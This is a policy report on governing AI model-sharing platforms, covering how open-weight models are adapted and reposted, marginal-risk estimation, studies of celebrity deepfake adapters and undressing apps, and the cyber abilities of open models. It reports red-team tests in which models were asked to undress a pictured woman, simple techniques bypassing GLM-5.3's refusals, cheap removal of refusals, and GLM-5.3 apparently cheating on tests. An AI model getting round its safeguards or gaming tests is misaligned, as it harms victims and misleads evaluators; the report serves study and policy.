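# Governing model-sharing platforms: how to limit the harmful reuse of trained AI models and keep sharing open

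## How AI models are shared, altered and copied

Model-sharing platforms are websites where people publish trained AI models for anyone to download. The largest, Hugging Face, holds more than three million. Many of these models are harmless or useful. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, surveyed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that the most downloaded one detects explicit images, perhaps for content moderation. But people have also used these platforms to spread models that produce hate speech, or sexual images of real people without their consent. Any attempt to limit such uses has to account for the fact that a model is a file, which others can copy and change.

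### What a copy of the weights allows

A modern AI model is a long calculation. The computer turns text or a picture into numbers, combines them with numbers stored in the model through many rounds of multiplication and addition, and turns the result into new text or a new picture. The stored numbers are called weights. The developer sets them during training by repeatedly running examples through the calculation, measuring how far each result is from the right one, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. For a large model, this can cost millions of dollars in computing. Training produces a file of weights, and anyone who has that file and a short program to run the calculation has the working model.

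Some companies keep that file on their own servers. Users send requests over the internet and get answers back, so the company can read requests, block some of them, close accounts, and change or withdraw the model for every customer at once. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, and its developer has none of these controls over downloaded copies. Anyone with a copy can run it at home, unmonitored, without an account or an internet connection, and can also alter it and pass it on.

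"Open" usually means less for AI models than for ordinary software. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains that definition, argues in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* that without data and code, everyone else inherits the original developer's design decisions as defaults. People who download a model can therefore change what it does but often cannot find out what it was trained on.

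On some benchmarks, the leading downloadable (open-weight) models reach scores similar to those of the best closed models only two to five months later, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news summary of Hugging Face's autumn report.

### One image model and its descendants

Suppose a small company trains an image model called Kestrel. Its 12 billion weights, at two bytes each, take up 24 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The company posts the file on Hugging Face under a licence that forbids sexual images of real people. It also supplies a filter, a separate program that blanks out nude pictures, but users can turn it off. Before the upload, the company decides which pictures Kestrel learns from, whether to release it and on what terms. Afterwards, it has little control beyond the licence and its own page on the platform.

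A few weeks later a hobbyist wants Kestrel to draw one particular actress. Fine-tuning the model, which means continuing its training on a small set of new examples, would change all 12 billion weights and take more memory than his computer has. He instead makes an adapter with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. In one layer, for example, the weights form a table W of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or almost 16.8 million numbers. LoRA replaces W with W + BA, where B is a table of 4,096 by 16 and A is a table of 16 by 4,096. The product BA is as large as W, but the hobbyist trains and stores only the 131,072 numbers in B and A, less than 1% of the number in W. He can usually do this with a few dozen photographs, a good gaming graphics card and some hours of training.

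He posts the adapter on Civitai, a platform for image models. The file contains none of Kestrel's weights but does nothing without them. Nobody tells the company. If it finds the adapter, it can cite its licence and ask Civitai to take the file down. Making an adapter is easier than training a model from scratch, but it is still not easy for everyone. In *When Models Meet Users*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) read 662 discussion threads on Hugging Face, mostly about language models, and found that users fine-tune mainly the smaller ones and struggle even with LoRA.

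A second user likes how the adapter renders the actress but finds the skin too waxy. She permanently adds the correction BA to Kestrel's weights, then averages the result with someone else's fine-tuned Kestrel that renders photographic skin well, weighting the first 60% and the second 40%. Such averages can work because both models started from the same weights and have not moved far from them. Merging takes no photographs or training, only a few minutes on a computer with enough memory. She uploads a full-size model, with no separate adapter file. If Civitai deletes the adapter now, the actress's likeness stays in the merged model. If the uploader does not say that her model comes from Kestrel, the company may never learn of it.

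The merged model is still too large for most home graphics cards. A third person, who converts popular models as a hobby, rounds each weight from 16 bits to 4. This compression, called quantization, shrinks the file to about 6 gigabytes and slightly reduces the model's quality. Liu and colleagues attribute the demand for it to users' limited graphics memory, and the supply is large. According to Hugging Face's summer report, quoted by Constellation Research, the third-largest source of derivatives on the platform is Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed and ready-to-tune versions of other people's models. Kestrel's maker now has even less evidence of where the model came from, since a byte-by-byte comparison with its own file finds no match.

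Finally, someone builds a hosted app, which Hugging Face calls a Space. It is a web page with a text box and a button, and it runs the compressed model. The builder needs a few dozen lines of code and a graphics processor, which the platform can supply. This step lets people with no technical skill use the model, since they need only a browser. It is also the easiest step to undo, because visitors never receive the weights and the platform can switch the page off for all of them at once. Kestrel's maker can't switch the page off and can only complain to the platform.

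A few derivatives can account for most of a model's descendants. Laufer and colleagues traced 146 derivatives of Granite 3.1, an IBM language model, over five generations. Eighteen came directly from the original, and the other 128 all descend from two of those eighteen. The model with the most direct derivatives on the platform was FLUX.1-dev, an image model. Merges were much rarer than other kinds of derivative. These family trees are based on the parent models that uploaders declare, so they omit derivatives whose uploaders don't declare a parent.

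People download altered versions of AI models as well as the originals. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) attributes 21% of Hugging Face downloads to models fine-tuned on worked examples, 16% to models given further general training and 4% to compressed copies. Models at least two steps removed from an original accounted for 7% of downloads.

### Why nobody can recall a copy

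If the company regrets the release and deletes Kestrel's page, nobody can download the model from that page any more. Programs that download the file every time they start will also stop working until their owners point them to another copy. Copies on private drives and those that other users have posted elsewhere will still run, because each download is a complete copy and the weights are only numbers, with no expiry date or link back to the maker. The adapter, the merged model and the compressed version will also keep working, because they never depended on the company's page.

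The company can publish a safer version of Kestrel, but nobody has to switch to it. It can declare the licence void, which may give it a legal claim against people it can identify but does not delete existing copies. It also cannot count those copies. Download figures include repeated downloads of the same model by automated systems, as Hugging Face (2026) concedes in its spring report, and miss files passed from one person to another on a drive.

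### The platforms and who owns them

*Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes model-sharing sites as a new kind of user-generated content platform. People upload models and datasets, and others download them, query them or build on them. Four of these sites matter most for this report.

| Platform | What it hosts |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Models of every kind, datasets and hosted apps |
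| Civitai | Image-generation models, including many fine-tuned versions and adapters |
| GitHub (Microsoft) | Mainly program code, including the code for running and altering models, and some models |
| ModelScope (Alibaba) | Models, datasets and hosted apps, chiefly for users in China |

Hugging Face began in New York in 2016 as a chatbot company and later turned to hosting. By late 2026 it had 18 million users. According to 凤凰网's summary of the autumn report, the platform had more than 3 million public models, 1 million datasets and 1.5 million hosted apps. About 2 million repositories (the folders that hold any of these) were new in the first ten months of the year, or roughly 6,500 a day. There are more than 170,000 derivatives of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba.

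According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese article on the summer report, 1.5% of model repositories account for 99.2% of downloads, and 85.6% of models have had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime. A platform that closely monitored only its popular models would therefore cover nearly all downloads, but it would miss harm from rarely downloaded models. For example, an adapter that generates images of one schoolgirl can hurt her even if only one person downloads it.

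On 3 September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Fortune (2026), citing a securities filing, reported that the parties expect to close the deal in the first half of 2027. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that this was still the plan on 4 December, and that regulators had yet to clear the deal.

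Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised in the announcement that the platform would stay open to every model builder, that developers could still choose their own models, clouds and hardware, and that nobody would need Nvidia's chips to use it. One reason to want more than a promise is that Nvidia is, by its own account, the largest contributor of open models and data to the site it is buying. Hugging Face also reportedly refused $500 million from Nvidia a year earlier because its founders wanted to stay independent (Nusca, 2026, *It's official*). The US Justice Department is reportedly asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia control a basic distribution point for AI and use it against rivals (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). Huang's promise of neutrality covers suppliers and hardware. He says Nvidia can help improve safety, but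 he doesn't commit to any rule about which models the platform will refuse.

### Two problems, and three parties who can act

The harms that worry critics of open sharing come in two kinds, and they call for different remedies.

Shared models can be abused. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine learning researcher, fine-tuned GPT-J, an open language model, on more than 130 million posts from a 4chan forum known for far-right hate. He used the resulting chatbot to post more than 30,000 times on the forum, and uploaded the model, GPT-4chan, to Hugging Face, where visitors could download it with one click or try it in the browser. According to Gorwa and Veale, Hugging Face's chief executive first offered to leave the model up if Kilcher added warnings and turned off the browser version and one-click deployment. Staff then blocked access to it completely. Kilcher had made a harmless model toxic,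 and the makers of "uncensored" models similarly alter existing models so that they no longer refuse harmful requests. A harasser may also be able to use a general-purpose model without altering it.

The other kind is repurposing, in which someone uses a model exactly as its developer released it, but for a purpose that the people whose data trained it never agreed to. For example, a group of hospitals might train a model on patients' scans to find early tumours and publish the weights for other doctors. An insurer could then download the model and run it on applicants' scans to set their premiums. The patients gave their scans for medicine, so this is repurposing even though the insurer has not altered the model or used it to produce obscene or hateful output. Some data holders already try to prevent this. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech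 models for te reo Māori under a licence meant to keep the recordings with the communities that gave them. Lawyers use the term "purpose limitation" for the general idea of restricting data to the uses it was given for.

Platforms can often find signs of abuse, such as an actress's name in a title or sample pictures on the model's page. Repurposing leaves no such signs, because the insurer's download looks the same as a hospital's and the insurer does the rest on its own computers.

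Three parties can act before the harm is done. The developer, who trains the model, has the most power and can use it early, by leaving nude photographs out of the training data or keeping the weights on its own servers. The platform can refuse a model, require a name before each download, and search for and delete models, but only on its own servers. The uploader writes the description, decides whether to name the parent model, picks the licence and can take the file down. On the day of Kestrel's release the developer and the uploader were the same company. At every later step the uploader had no connection to that company, which is increasingly common. According to Hugging Face's spring report, developers with no company or institution behind them accounted for 17% of the platform's downloads before 2022 and 39% in 2025, and many of them compress, adapt and repost other people's models.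 A legal duty on uploaders would therefore often fall on hobbyists.

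## Estimating the harm that hosting a model adds

The "marginal risk" of sharing a model is the harm that sharing it adds to what people could already do without it. Some of the harm done with a shared model might have happened anyway, because the abuser could have used older software, found a copy on another site or paid someone to do the work. A platform overestimates its own effect if it attributes every misuse to its hosting, but underestimates it if it assumes that abusers will always find another way.

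*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposed a procedure for estimating the harm that hosting a model adds. The procedure is adapted from threat modelling, the computer security practice of listing who might attack a system, how they would do it and what defences already exist. Most of the paper's 25 authors were academics, but some worked at Hugging Face, Meta and GitHub, which publish or host open models.

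### The six steps

Suppose a company is about to publish the weights of a language model that writes fluent, personalized emails, and someone fears that fraudsters will use it to trick people into revealing their passwords. The procedure would run as follows.

1. Name the threat: who would misuse the model, with what resources, and how. Here, small gangs would write emails that mention the victim's employer and colleagues. A state spy agency works differently and needs a separate analysis.
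2. Estimate the existing risk without open models. Gangs already write such emails by hand, and some of their victims already fall for them.
3. List the existing defences. Spam filters and warnings built into the operating system stop many of these emails, whether a person or a machine wrote them.
4. Look for evidence of added harm, given that risk and those defences. If the filters catch the new emails as often as the old ones, a better-written email may add few victims.
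5. Work out how easily people could defend against whatever harm is left. The makers of spam filters can retrain them, perhaps with the help of the same open model.
6. State the assumptions. This estimate might depend on gangs being slow to adopt new tools, or on the model staying expensive to run.

The estimate depends heavily on the comparison in step 4. Kapoor and colleagues wrote mainly about developers deciding whether to publish weights. A developer's alternative is often to keep the model closed, which lets it monitor requests and refuse some of them. Kapoor and colleagues warn against treating closed models as safe, since users get round those safeguards too.

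A platform, by contrast, decides whether to host a model that already exists. If Civitai refuses the adapter of an actress that the hobbyist from the Kestrel example made, he can still post it on a forum or send it to friends. Civitai makes the file easy to find and use by providing a search box, sample pictures, a download button and an audience that wants such files. Hosting adds even more when the platform also runs the model, because visitors then don't need a graphics card or technical skill.

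Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published analyses of misuse, on subjects from voice-cloning scams to biological weapons, against their six steps. They judged six of the analyses incomplete, meaning that those analyses did not establish added harm on their own, though the harm may still exist. They also note that their procedure gives no way to weigh the harm of a release against its benefits or to count what people lose when a developer keeps a model closed, and that it misses dangers nobody has thought of yet. A platform can use the six steps to estimate harm, but it needs further arguments to decide what to refuse.

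### Sexual deepfakes

A deepfake is a realistic synthetic image or video of an identifiable person. A sexual deepfake made without that person's consent is a form of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Kapoor and colleagues worked through this case. The makers are mostly individuals, or groups on services such as Reddit and Telegram, and they target both celebrities and people they know. Before open image models existed, abusers used Photoshop for years, and by 2020 a single Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. The main defences came after images were posted. Social networks removed them, and a non-profit called StopNCII coordinated the removal of known images across sites.

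Open image models made it possible to fine-tune a model to draw one particular person, and once someone had posted the result, others could use it without Photoshop skills. Makers of closed image models can block requests for such images, but users of open models can easily get round the blocks. Kapoor and colleagues cite several incidents with identifiable victims and conclude that open models add considerable risk here, though they do not try to measure how much.

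Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, supplied some of the missing numbers. They collected every model on Civitai that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity", from the site's launch in November 2022 to the end of 2024. These 34,439 models had 14.9 million downloads in total. Four in five were tagged as LoRA, an adapter method that takes little compute. Uploaders applied the "Celebrity" tag loosely. More than 1,000 of the models also had an Instagram tag, and one showed a person with fewer than 10,000 followers there.

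The study does not show how many of these models people used for sexual images, because the researchers chose on ethical grounds not to generate any pictures. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the models "sexy", but only 0.2% "nude" and 0.1% "nsfw" (not safe for work). These tags probably understate the sexual use. At the time, Civitai banned sexual pictures of real people from its pages but did not clearly ban models that could make them, so uploaders had good reason to keep explicit words out of their descriptions. Some of the models must also serve harmless fan art. The 34,439 models therefore all depict particular people, but an unknown share of them produce NCII.

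The study's most quoted figure, that 96% of deepfake models target women, comes from a different and smaller sample. The researchers gathered 15,349 versions of two popular families of image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux, from Civitai and Hugging Face, and labelled each by hand from its name and description. About 2,080 depicted identifiable people, 1,884 on Civitai and 197 on Hugging Face. To keep the work manageable, the researchers had left out models with few downloads (fewer than 250 on Civitai). This filter probably removed many adapters of private individuals, because only a few acquaintances would want them.

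Making such a model takes few resources. Many uploaders wrote that they had used only 20 pictures of the person, and online guides recommend a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, which a keen gamer might own. The study's figure of 15 minutes is the time advertised in a tutorial video, so a beginner should expect to need longer.

During the study, Hawkins worked at Google DeepMind, which makes closed image models. But the counts come from public data, and a second team reached a similar total with a different method. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, downloaded Civitai's records for 231,252 models and found 33,804 adapters that the platform's own data marked as depicting a real person, or 15% of all adapters on the site. They identified 8,243 different people depicted in these adapters, most often actors, by asking three language models who each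 name belonged to. This method works only for people with some public record.

The same study found that, among 40.6 million images posted by Civitai's users, the share rated not safe for work rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% at the end of December 2024. Civitai assigned those ratings using both automatic classifiers and manual review, and such classifiers wrongly flag pictures of women as explicit more often than pictures of men. The figure also appears to include everything above the mildest of five ratings, so some of these images may be only suggestive. Many also show nobody real, since almost a third of the models on the site are tagged "anime". The trend is good evidence that Civitai became mainly a place for sexual content, but it does not measure how much of that content is abusive.

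Wagner and Cetinic attribute part of the rise to the platform's design. Civitai ran a leaderboard for makers of celebrity models and let users tip them in a site currency. The money can't have mattered much, since Hawkins and colleagues count only about $1,500 in tips to "Celebrity" models, or four cents a model. Status may have mattered more. People who wanted sexual content may also have gathered on Civitai because other sites were stricter, in which case the design encouraged less of that content than the trend suggests. Both studies describe the site as it was at the end of 2024, before Civitai banned models of real people.

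### What people ask hosted apps to do

Someone who wants a nude picture of a classmate can upload any photograph of her to an image-editing app, whereas an adapter of an actress would be no use to them. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) examined the apps hosted on Hugging Face in *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for the European non-profit AI Forensics. Hugging Face's rules forbid sexual content made without the consent of the people shown. The researchers investigated whether the apps had safeguards, whether the models behind them would undress someone, and whether users wanted that.

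To check for safeguards, the researchers took up to 100 of the most-liked apps in each of 14 categories and had a language model, GLM-5.2, read the source code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% contained any check on the pictures they produced, and none checked the user's request or uploaded photograph. The report does not give how many apps the model checked, but the sampling method limits the number to 1,400. A language model can miss a safeguard in unfamiliar code, and reading an app's source code would miss a filter inside an outside service that the app calls.

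The researchers then tested nine models that power leading image-editing apps. They gave each one an AI-generated picture of a woman and a single plain request to undress her, without trying to get around its safeguards. Seven complied. Nine models and one request are too few to estimate how many image editors would comply overall, but the test shows that users of popular apps didn't need a special model or a trick to make these images.

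To find out what users wanted, AI Forensics put its own image-editing apps on Hugging Face, with nothing in their names or descriptions to suggest sexual use, and recorded what people typed. The apps produced no pictures and showed every user an error message. In a week the researchers collected 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages, which Google's language model Gemma 4 sorted into categories. The report's percentages have different denominators, so approximate counts are easier to compare.

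| What the request sought | Share reported | Share of what | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something sexual | 73% | All submissions | 789 |
| To undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the photograph | 83% | Sexual requests | 655 |
| Sexual images of a minor | 6.7% | Sexual requests | 53 |
| An edit of a recognisable public figure | 3.6% | All submissions | 39 |

About three in five submissions were therefore attempts to sexualise someone in an uploaded picture. Of those people, 95% were women and few were famous. The victims in the Civitai studies were very different, with actors the most common, which suggests that counting celebrity models misses most of the people at risk.

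These numbers have weaknesses too. Bouchaud and Semenzin checked a subset of the classifier's labels by hand, but they report no error rate. This matters most for the smallest categories, since a few dozen mistakes could halve or double the number of requests about minors. They also could not tell which photographs showed real people and which were AI-generated.

To protect users' privacy, Bouchaud and Semenzin recorded no accounts or internet addresses, so they counted requests, not people. Someone who gets an error message is likely to reword the request and try again, so the 1,081 submissions may come from a few hundred persistent users. Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because apps that advertise undressing would attract more such requests. That is plausible for those apps but less certain for image editors in general, because people with ordinary requests may prefer established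 apps, while people refused by other services may try every new one.

The report also mentions posts on Hugging Face that compare rival undressing services by price and quality. If Hugging Face shut down every such app, some users would move to these competitors, but none of these studies measured how many. The harm that hosting adds comes only from the abusive requests that would not have succeeded elsewhere.

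The platform can do a lot about this with modest effort. Kapoor and colleagues thought it hopeless to stop the spread of general image models, many of which run on a laptop or even a phone, but feasible to crack down on models tailored for NCII. Hosted apps are even easier to control because they run on the platform's machines. In August, AI Forensics built a working prototype that automatically tests whether an app will undress someone.

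### Language models without refusals

Developers train most language models to refuse certain requests, such as a request for a program to break into a bank. Anyone with the weights can remove these refusals cheaply, and people post the resulting "uncensored" models on platforms. The marginal risk of such a model depends on how much more it helps a criminal than a search engine, an ordinary hacking tool or a closed model does.

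In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws. Attackers already had good tools for it, some of them decades old, and defenders could use the same tools to find and repair flaws first. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used an open model for this purpose. Closed models did not offer much protection either, because a request to find a flaw looks the same whether it comes from an attacker or the software's owner. They based their conclusion on the stated assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that the advantage would not shift to attackers as models improved.

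Those assumptions became harder to defend in 2026. An attacker who finds a software flaw still needs an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to take control of the software. Early in the year Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had turned a browser flaw into an exploit in only two cases, after hundreds of attempts on dozens of flaws, and those exploits worked only with some of the browser's protections switched off. In April the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was so much better at writing exploits that Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders.

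Open models were not far behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, rated the open-weight Chinese model, released in June, as equal in cyber ability to Opus 4.6, released in February. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found the same on its narrower cyber tasks. That gap gives defenders about four months to prepare before anyone can download a model with comparable abilities.

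GLM-5.3 followed in August. Its maker, Z.ai, had trained it to find software flaws and at first gave access only to chosen security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company then published the weights. In tests for Anthropic, described in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) gave the model known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, and counted how often it built a complete exploit. It succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), against 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview, according to Vonk's *Open weights, no brakes* (2026). On a harder set of 100 tasks drawn from widely used open-source programs, GLM-5.3 took full control in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%. Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 had both scored zero.

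All these tests ran on isolated computers against targets set up for the purpose. Known flaws are also easier to attack than undiscovered ones because somebody has already found them, and users may have installed the fix. But one of Anthropic's researchers ran GLM-5.3 on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

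GLM-5.3 also had weak safeguards. Fasano and colleagues bypassed its refusals with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of attempts, depending on the test. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. According to Vonk, removing GLM-5.3's refusals altogether costs about $1,200.

Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this result, but others have confirmed parts of it. CAISI had named GLM-5.3 the open-weight model with the strongest cyber abilities twelve days before Anthropic's study appeared. The research group Epoch AI used the model to build a web page that could copy files from the computer of anyone who visited it with the Firefox browser. The security firm Irregular recorded successes in multi-stage attacks, but *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the firm also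 caught the model cheating on some tests. Scores on tests that check only the final answer may therefore exaggerate the model's skill, but Epoch AI's result is harder to dismiss because the page does copy files.

There is less evidence of actual harm. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quoted a security consultant who had seen hackers on Russian-language forums discuss how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them. These discussions show interest in the model, but not that anyone used it in an attack. More than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models and generally favours them, pointed out that there was little public sign of change. He added that even an accidental release of Mythos in April would have left the world more or less fine.

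A few weeks later, there was a rush of newly disclosed critical flaws in widely used software, which people in the industry called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted to being nervous about it. He mainly argues that an exploit is one of several steps in an attack. Someone who has built Epoch AI's web page must still lure victims to it and avoid getting caught. The disclosures are ambiguous evidence, because defenders who use AI to find and report flaws also produce a rush of disclosures, and nothing Lambert cites traces an attack to GLM-5.3.

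The 2024 judgement that open models add little cyber risk no longer holds in its original form. Defenders did get better tools first, as was assumed in 2024, and they used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. But their lead lasted only about five months, and it is still unknown how much GLM-5.3 has since added to actual break-ins.

Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024, which found that a language model gave people no significantly better access to the information needed for a biological attack than the internet did. Kapoor and colleagues also suggested that information might not be the main obstacle, and that society could do more to stop an attacker at later stages. That may well still be true, but the test results are too old to settle much. Language models have since become much better at building exploits, though they still fail in most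 attempts, and their knowledge of biology has probably improved too. Removing a model's refusals adds risk only if the model knows something useful that is hard to find elsewhere, and the 2024 tests cannot show whether a model of late 2026 does.

### Could abusers manage without the platform?

A common defence of hosting is that determined people would make the same models themselves. Someone who wants an adapter of an actress can train one from 20 photographs, and someone who wants GLM-5.3 without refusals can remove them for $1,200. Deleting the ready-made versions would then make these people spend an evening or some money, and would deprive researchers and hobbyists who had done nothing wrong of those versions.

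Few people are determined enough to set up image-generation software themselves. Suppose that 1,000 students at a large university would make a nude picture of a classmate if it took one minute, and that 20 of them have the equipment and patience to set up the software at home. A free app on a platform saves those 20 some time, but the other 980 would not make the pictures without it. Almost all the added harm comes from people who would not have managed alone, so the fact that 20 students could do without the app does not show that it is harmless.

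The real figures for Civitai fit this picture. The "Celebrity" models that Hawkins and colleagues counted came from 2,804 people. Half of them uploaded only one model, and one account posted 975. On average, users downloaded each uploader's models about 5,300 times. Some downloads are repeats, and some downloaders could have trained an adapter themselves, but most probably would not have. Liu and colleagues' finding that Hugging Face users struggle even with LoRA supports this, though the threads they read were mostly about language models.

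The argument from determination is stronger for cyberattacks. Extortion gangs can afford $1,200 and can hire someone with the skill. Those who can't afford it are also the least likely to manage the rest of an attack, such as breaking in, spreading through a company's network and collecting a ransom. According to a summary on the site 4o4-ai, *claude mythos and misguided open weight fearmongering*, Lambert made the related point in the spring that downloading a model's weights does not give anyone the computers and supporting software needed to use it well.

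But a capable model can also help with those other steps. The founder of one security firm told Axios that GLM-5.2 could help intruders find their way through a network as an elite human attacker would. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects such models to make attacks that still need human guidance much less work, and to run long romance and investment frauds with little supervision. He thinks a weaker model that anyone can download is more dangerous than a stronger one that its maker controls, but he does not think the main response should be to deny attackers access. He and Lambert disagree about how many steps in an attack still need a skilled person, and that number has been falling.

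### What a platform can see

A platform can observe much more of its own contribution to sexual deepfakes than to cyberattacks. An adapter's page shows its name, sample pictures and download count, and some adapter files contain the captions used in training. Wagner and Cetinic could read these captions in many of the most popular models, and about 5.6% of those included keywords that usually refer to sexualised minors. When a platform hosts an app, users' requests pass through the platform's computers, which is why a small non-profit could measure demand in a week. The victim can also recognise herself in the picture and complain.

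Almost none of this is true of a general language model. A platform can't tell from the model's page whether the next person to download it works for a hospital's security team or for a gang attacking hospitals. The model then runs on computers the platform doesn't control. A break-in rarely leaves a sign of which model wrote the exploit, and the gang could have used a different model or a human programmer. The most serious attacks are also rare, so a platform can learn little about harm from download counts. A model with a million downloads may have caused no harm, even though a single download could lead to the theft of a country's medical records.

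Platforms that host an uncensored copy of a model usually host the original too, so the harm the copy adds depends partly on how well the original refuses. If simple techniques get round GLM-5.3's refusals most of the time, a version with the refusals removed adds convenience but little ability, and deleting only that version would barely slow a serious attacker. When a model's refusals hold up well, however, the uncensored copy gives unskilled users answers they could not get from the original. To tell which case applies, a platform has to test how well the original refuses and what it can do once it stops refusing. Download records do not show either, and for the largest models, governments and rival developers have so far done the testing.

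## Deciding which models a platform should refuse

Moderators can judge most photographs by looking at them, but they can't judge a model file this way, because it is a long list of numbers and the harm it does depends on how people later use it. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) argues that foreseeing harm from models takes more in-depth analysis than foreseeing harm from static content. But a platform that receives thousands of uploads a day also needs rules that moderators can apply quickly and explain to the uploaders they turn away.

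### Content and tool at once

A model can contain material that would be unlawful to post by itself. Language models memorise parts of their training data, so a user who types the start of a passage sometimes gets the rest word for word. According to Gorwa and Veale, GPT-J, the model that Kilcher turned into GPT-4chan, memorised at least 1% of its training data. Models can also produce material that wasn't in any single training document, such as a biography of a private person pieced together from scattered posts, or a recognisable voice saying words its owner never said.

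Gorwa and Veale argue that if a simple request makes a model reproduce an illegal text, hosting the model is in effect hosting the text. They compare the model to a compressed file of the text, which few people would call lawful just because the user has to unpack it first. This argument works well for exact copies that anyone can retrieve, but it helps less with an image model that produces an unlawful picture only after a user supplies a photograph and a carefully worded request. They leave open when the law should treat such a model like the picture. The platform usually can't check a model in advance, because it often has no access to the training data.

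After Hugging Face blocked GPT-4chan, one anonymous user objected that "a model is a tool." Researchers could have used it to build detectors of toxic speech, but it could also have helped harassers write abuse. Staff could not find a licence or an access gate that would confine the model to research. The company had no content policy for such a case, so its executives argued about it publicly on the model's discussion page.

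### Earlier cases on GitHub, Hugging Face and Civitai

Gorwa and Veale use similar disputes that GitHub had faced over ordinary software to show how much work a single decision can take. In October 2020 the American record industry's trade association cited a law against tools that break copy protection and demanded that GitHub remove youtube-dl, a program that downloads videos. GitHub took it down but, after a public outcry and apparently on legal advice, put it back because youtube-dl used the same general web technology as YouTube and broke no encryption. GitHub then set aside $1 million to help other developers contest such demands.

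In March 2021 GitHub removed code that exploited flaws in Microsoft's email server software, which hacking groups were already attacking. Security researchers routinely publish such code once a fix exists, and many suspected that GitHub was protecting its owner, Microsoft. GitHub drafted a rule against tools that support "ongoing and active attacks". After public consultation, it narrowed the rule to cases where attackers use GitHub's own servers to deliver malware. It still hosts Metasploit, a toolkit of known exploits that professionals use to test their clients' defences, although criminals can also use it to break in.

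GitHub treated two deepfake tools differently. One swaps any face in a video for another, and its makers wrote that it was not for "inappropriate content". GitHub kept it, and for about a year seems to have required users to log in before downloading it. The other tool's only function was to make women in photographs appear nude. GitHub removed copies of it in 2019, citing a ban on "sexually obscene content". People could abuse either tool, but the second had almost no other use. The ban was written for pictures and did not suit software well. Gorwa and Veale still found copies of the second tool on the site in late 2023.

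GitHub's current rule, in *Synthetic Media and AI Tools*, covers tools that are designed for, or in any way encourage, the use of AI to make sexual images of people without their consent, sexual material involving minors, or terrorist propaganda. Moderators look at how a project is configured and marketed, its documentation, the sites it links to and the help its maintainers give users.

Hugging Face's first content policy, from August 2022, had clear rules for comments but none for models. It extended its rules to models in June 2023. That year it also removed a model that apparently imitated the singing voice of Xi Jinping, China's leader. Staff cited the licence of the software behind the model, which forbade political activities, and did not argue that the model was harmful. Hugging Face published a redacted version of the complaint, so it is unclear who made it. It removed a second model,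 named after Winnie the Pooh, without publishing a complaint. GitHub had received a demand to remove similar voice models in 2021, on the ground that they broke Chinese law, and apparently refused to remove them worldwide. A platform that enforces any condition an uploader or developer writes can end up refusing political satire that is lawful in most of the countries it serves.

Civitai started with almost no moderation. In 2023, it banned suggestive pictures of real people. Moderators enforced the ban by checking new pictures made with a model before publication, but only if the uploader had marked the model as depicting a real person or a minor. Someone planning abuse has little reason to mark a model this way, and some uploaders hid a celebrity's likeness behind a code word. In 2025, Civitai banned all models of real people.

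### Four tests for refusal

Gorwa and Veale distinguish three things a platform could judge: a model's intended use, its actual misuse, and its possible or likely uses. They compare these to the legal standards of intent, knowledge and strict liability (responsibility regardless of fault). Their first category combines how someone built a model with how someone describes it. Splitting that category in two gives four tests, and the split is useful because an uploader can rewrite a description in a minute but has to retrain a model to change what it learned.

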